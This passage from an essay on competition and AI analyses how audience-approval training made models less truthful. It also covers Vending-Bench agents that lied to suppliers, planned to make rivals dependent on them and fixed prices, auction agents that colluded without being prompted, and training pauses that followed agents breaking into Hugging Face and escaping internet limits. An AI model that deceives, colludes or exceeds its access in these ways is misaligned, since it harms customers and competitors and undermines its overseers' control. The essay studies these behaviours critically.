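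*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. The process could undermine itself, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, and customers without wages stop buying the products that pay for the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome such resistance. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how much institutions depend on human labour, because no society has ever done without it.

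One part of the argument is easier to test. According to it, where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models that learn from an audience's approval. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, as a name for competition that makes everyone give up what they value.

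El and Zou had two small models with published weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning version. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

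They then tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items of each kind and had GPT-4o, a stronger model, check for false or harmful statements. These are the results for text feedback. A model no better than its original would win 50 percent of the contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False messages before training | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
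| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Training made five of the six models less truthful, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

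Some of the effects are much smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. Even the 14 percent rise is only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. If each of the 1,024 products got one pitch, that is 23 misleading pitches before training and 27 after, a difference that could easily be chance. El and Zou ran their check three times, which reduces grading errors but not the random variation in which pitches the model wrote. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is far too large to be chance.

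It is also unclear whether audiences preferred the messages because of the falsehoods. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. Audiences may have liked concrete detail, which a model can supply most easily by making it up. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, a change that probably won it few votes. In terms of Sober's toy, there may have been selection *for* vividness but only selection *of* falsehood. An experimenter could test this by deleting the false claims from the winning messages and rerunning the contests.

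El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent), so the gain in approval wasn't limited to simulated shoppers. But they only read the descriptions and never received the products, so they couldn't find out, for example, that a watch case wasn't silicone.

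El and Zou's experiment shows that rewarding approval can spread dishonesty that nobody asked for. It doesn't show an end arising from selection alone, because they chose approval as the criterion and controlled every round of training. The result is closer to breeding hens for egg production and getting aggressive hens as a side effect.

### Agents that run vending machines

Other experiments give an agent a business to run and tell it what to aim for. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one in which AI models manage a simulated vending machine and are scored on how much money they end up with. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of just over $8,000 over five runs. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

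Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, deceived others and sought power over them to win. It found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. That model still joined price cartels, but it did so less often and made less money than its predecessors.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, reports that the improvement didn't last in Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Fable 5 lied to a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, where it played against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

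Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an automated summary of that company's posts, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone. A few such comparisons can't establish that dishonesty raises earnings, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty.

The agents also broke agreements with each other. In a July 2026 run, all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

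Suppose three vending machines agree to charge $2.15 for a drink and share 300 customers a day equally. Each makes a daily profit of $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and every customer goes to the cheapest machine, it makes $192 that day. But if the other two start selling at cost the next morning, none of them makes a profit, and within two days the machine that cut its price has lost more than the $127 it gained. Breaking the agreement is profitable only if the others respond slowly or soon return to the agreed price, or if the year is nearly over. It also benefits customers, who would pay 65 cents less for a drink in a price war than under the cartel.

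The cartels in the Arena didn't come from selection, because the test doesn't copy successful agents and each run starts afresh. The agents pursued money because Andon Labs told them to, and they formed cartels to get it, which nobody had told them to do. Selection would begin if companies chose agents by their scores on such tests. Hendrycks's prediction would then depend on whether cheating had helped the agents score well.

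### What rivalry does to the developers

Developers can train bad habits out of a model, but that takes time, and competitors put pressure on them to move faster. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Marx described this kind of pressure among factory owners.

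In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI made a similar point in a comment reprinted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this automation. Not all of them wanted a slowdown. A Google employee quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but that having a plan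 was better than panicking.

OpenAI then briefly paused training more than once. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety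 tests, WSJ reports* that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

Anthropic followed in November by delaying the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

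So Gao was wrong that nobody would stop alone, but the pauses were short. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports Amodei's view that six weeks matters because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about an eighth of it and Anthropic's six weeks nearly half. A company that pauses alone can stay ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead. By that reasoning, only the leader can risk a pause, and only a short one. Anthropic's delay fits its February policy, since it had a good claim to be ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had said in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

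Caution may also be profitable, because companies won't want to give their data to a developer whose agents escape and attack strangers. Like Ruth's free Sundays, the pauses could have paid for themselves whatever the motive, and the public record doesn't show whether developers paused for safety or for profit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which competition, mainly for employees, could spread caution among AI companies. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their preferences help determine which practices survive competition. The effect is only as good as the researchers' judgment, and it would weaken if AI came to do most of the research.

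The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example can spread more than the company intends, because staying near the front also induces others to race towards AI far beyond human abilities. He also worries that candidates may cite a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that an example has the strongest effect on other companies' safety practices when it comes from the leader.

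### Agreeing to slow down

If every developer pauses for six weeks, the gaps between them stay the same. This is the main argument for pausing together, and company heads have increasingly made it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, after Amodei called for one. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits that developers would not cross without adequate safeguards, starting with a test of whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

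Other companies kept going in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plans.

An agreement to slow down AI development has the same structure as the vending machines' price floor. Each party gains if everyone keeps it, but gains more by breaking it while the others comply. It may also be illegal for the same reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that courts could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Unlike the price floor, which takes money from customers, a slowdown would be meant to protect people who never chose to take the risk. But a company that is behind could also call for one just to catch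 up.

Sol's rivals could presumably see its price, but outsiders can't easily see what a company is training. The first step in Amodei's September plan was therefore to give independent evaluators the kind of access to companies that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this alone. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. The risk is familiar from aviation. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security News Wire, blames Boeing's hiding of the 737 Max's limitations on pressure to catch up with Airbus.

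A law would solve more of these problems than a private agreement. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) summarizes Amodei's proposals, which include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He regards stopping AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. As of early December 2026, these were still proposals. Even a law would not end competition between countries, which, according to Dafoe, would limit how strict any one of them could be.

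### Markets designed for agents

Legislators and the companies that run online marketplaces can also set the terms on which AI agents compete for customers. If they do nothing, agents may end up competing on a criterion that nobody would have picked. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from sellers' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would spend their money on speed. The designer could change this by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once in random order.

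Another approach is to set rules under which agents do best by being honest. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two agents bid for an hour of computer time that is worth $10 to one owner and $7 to the other. If each bids what the hour is worth to its owner, the first agent wins and pays $7, and neither could do better with a different bid.

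Competition stops working if the agents can make a deal. The second agent could bid $1 in return for a share of the $6 that the first would save. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which language models could send each other messages. All the models tested used the messages to agree on price floors, without being prompted to. Capable traders can therefore produce a worse result for the other side of the market than Gode and Sunder's random traders. Blocking the messages would help, but Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that even simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

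A marketplace can also punish false claims. Suppose a seller's agent wins 50 percent of its contests if it is honest and 55 percent if it invents details, and each sale earns $10. If buyers catch the invention in one of every ten sales won this way, a fine of just over $9 each time makes lying less profitable than honesty. El and Zou's simulated audience had no way to detect false claims.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes agent markets that people design from ones that simply emerge, and markets that are sealed off from the human economy from ones that aren't. They expect that, without deliberate effort, a large agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy. One of their proposals is to give every user's agent the same budget of a special currency to bid with for scarce resources. An auction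 would then give equal weight to what each person wants, regardless of how much money they have. This answers the old objection that markets ignore people who can't pay, but only for whatever the special currency can buy.

Marketplaces designed to stop agents from coordinating prices also have to survive competition. Sellers would rather use a marketplace that allows coordination, and buyers may not notice that they are paying more. If a lax marketplace can attract sellers and keep its buyers, strict ones will lose business to it. A law that applied the same rules to every marketplace would prevent this within one country, but agents could avoid it by trading abroad.
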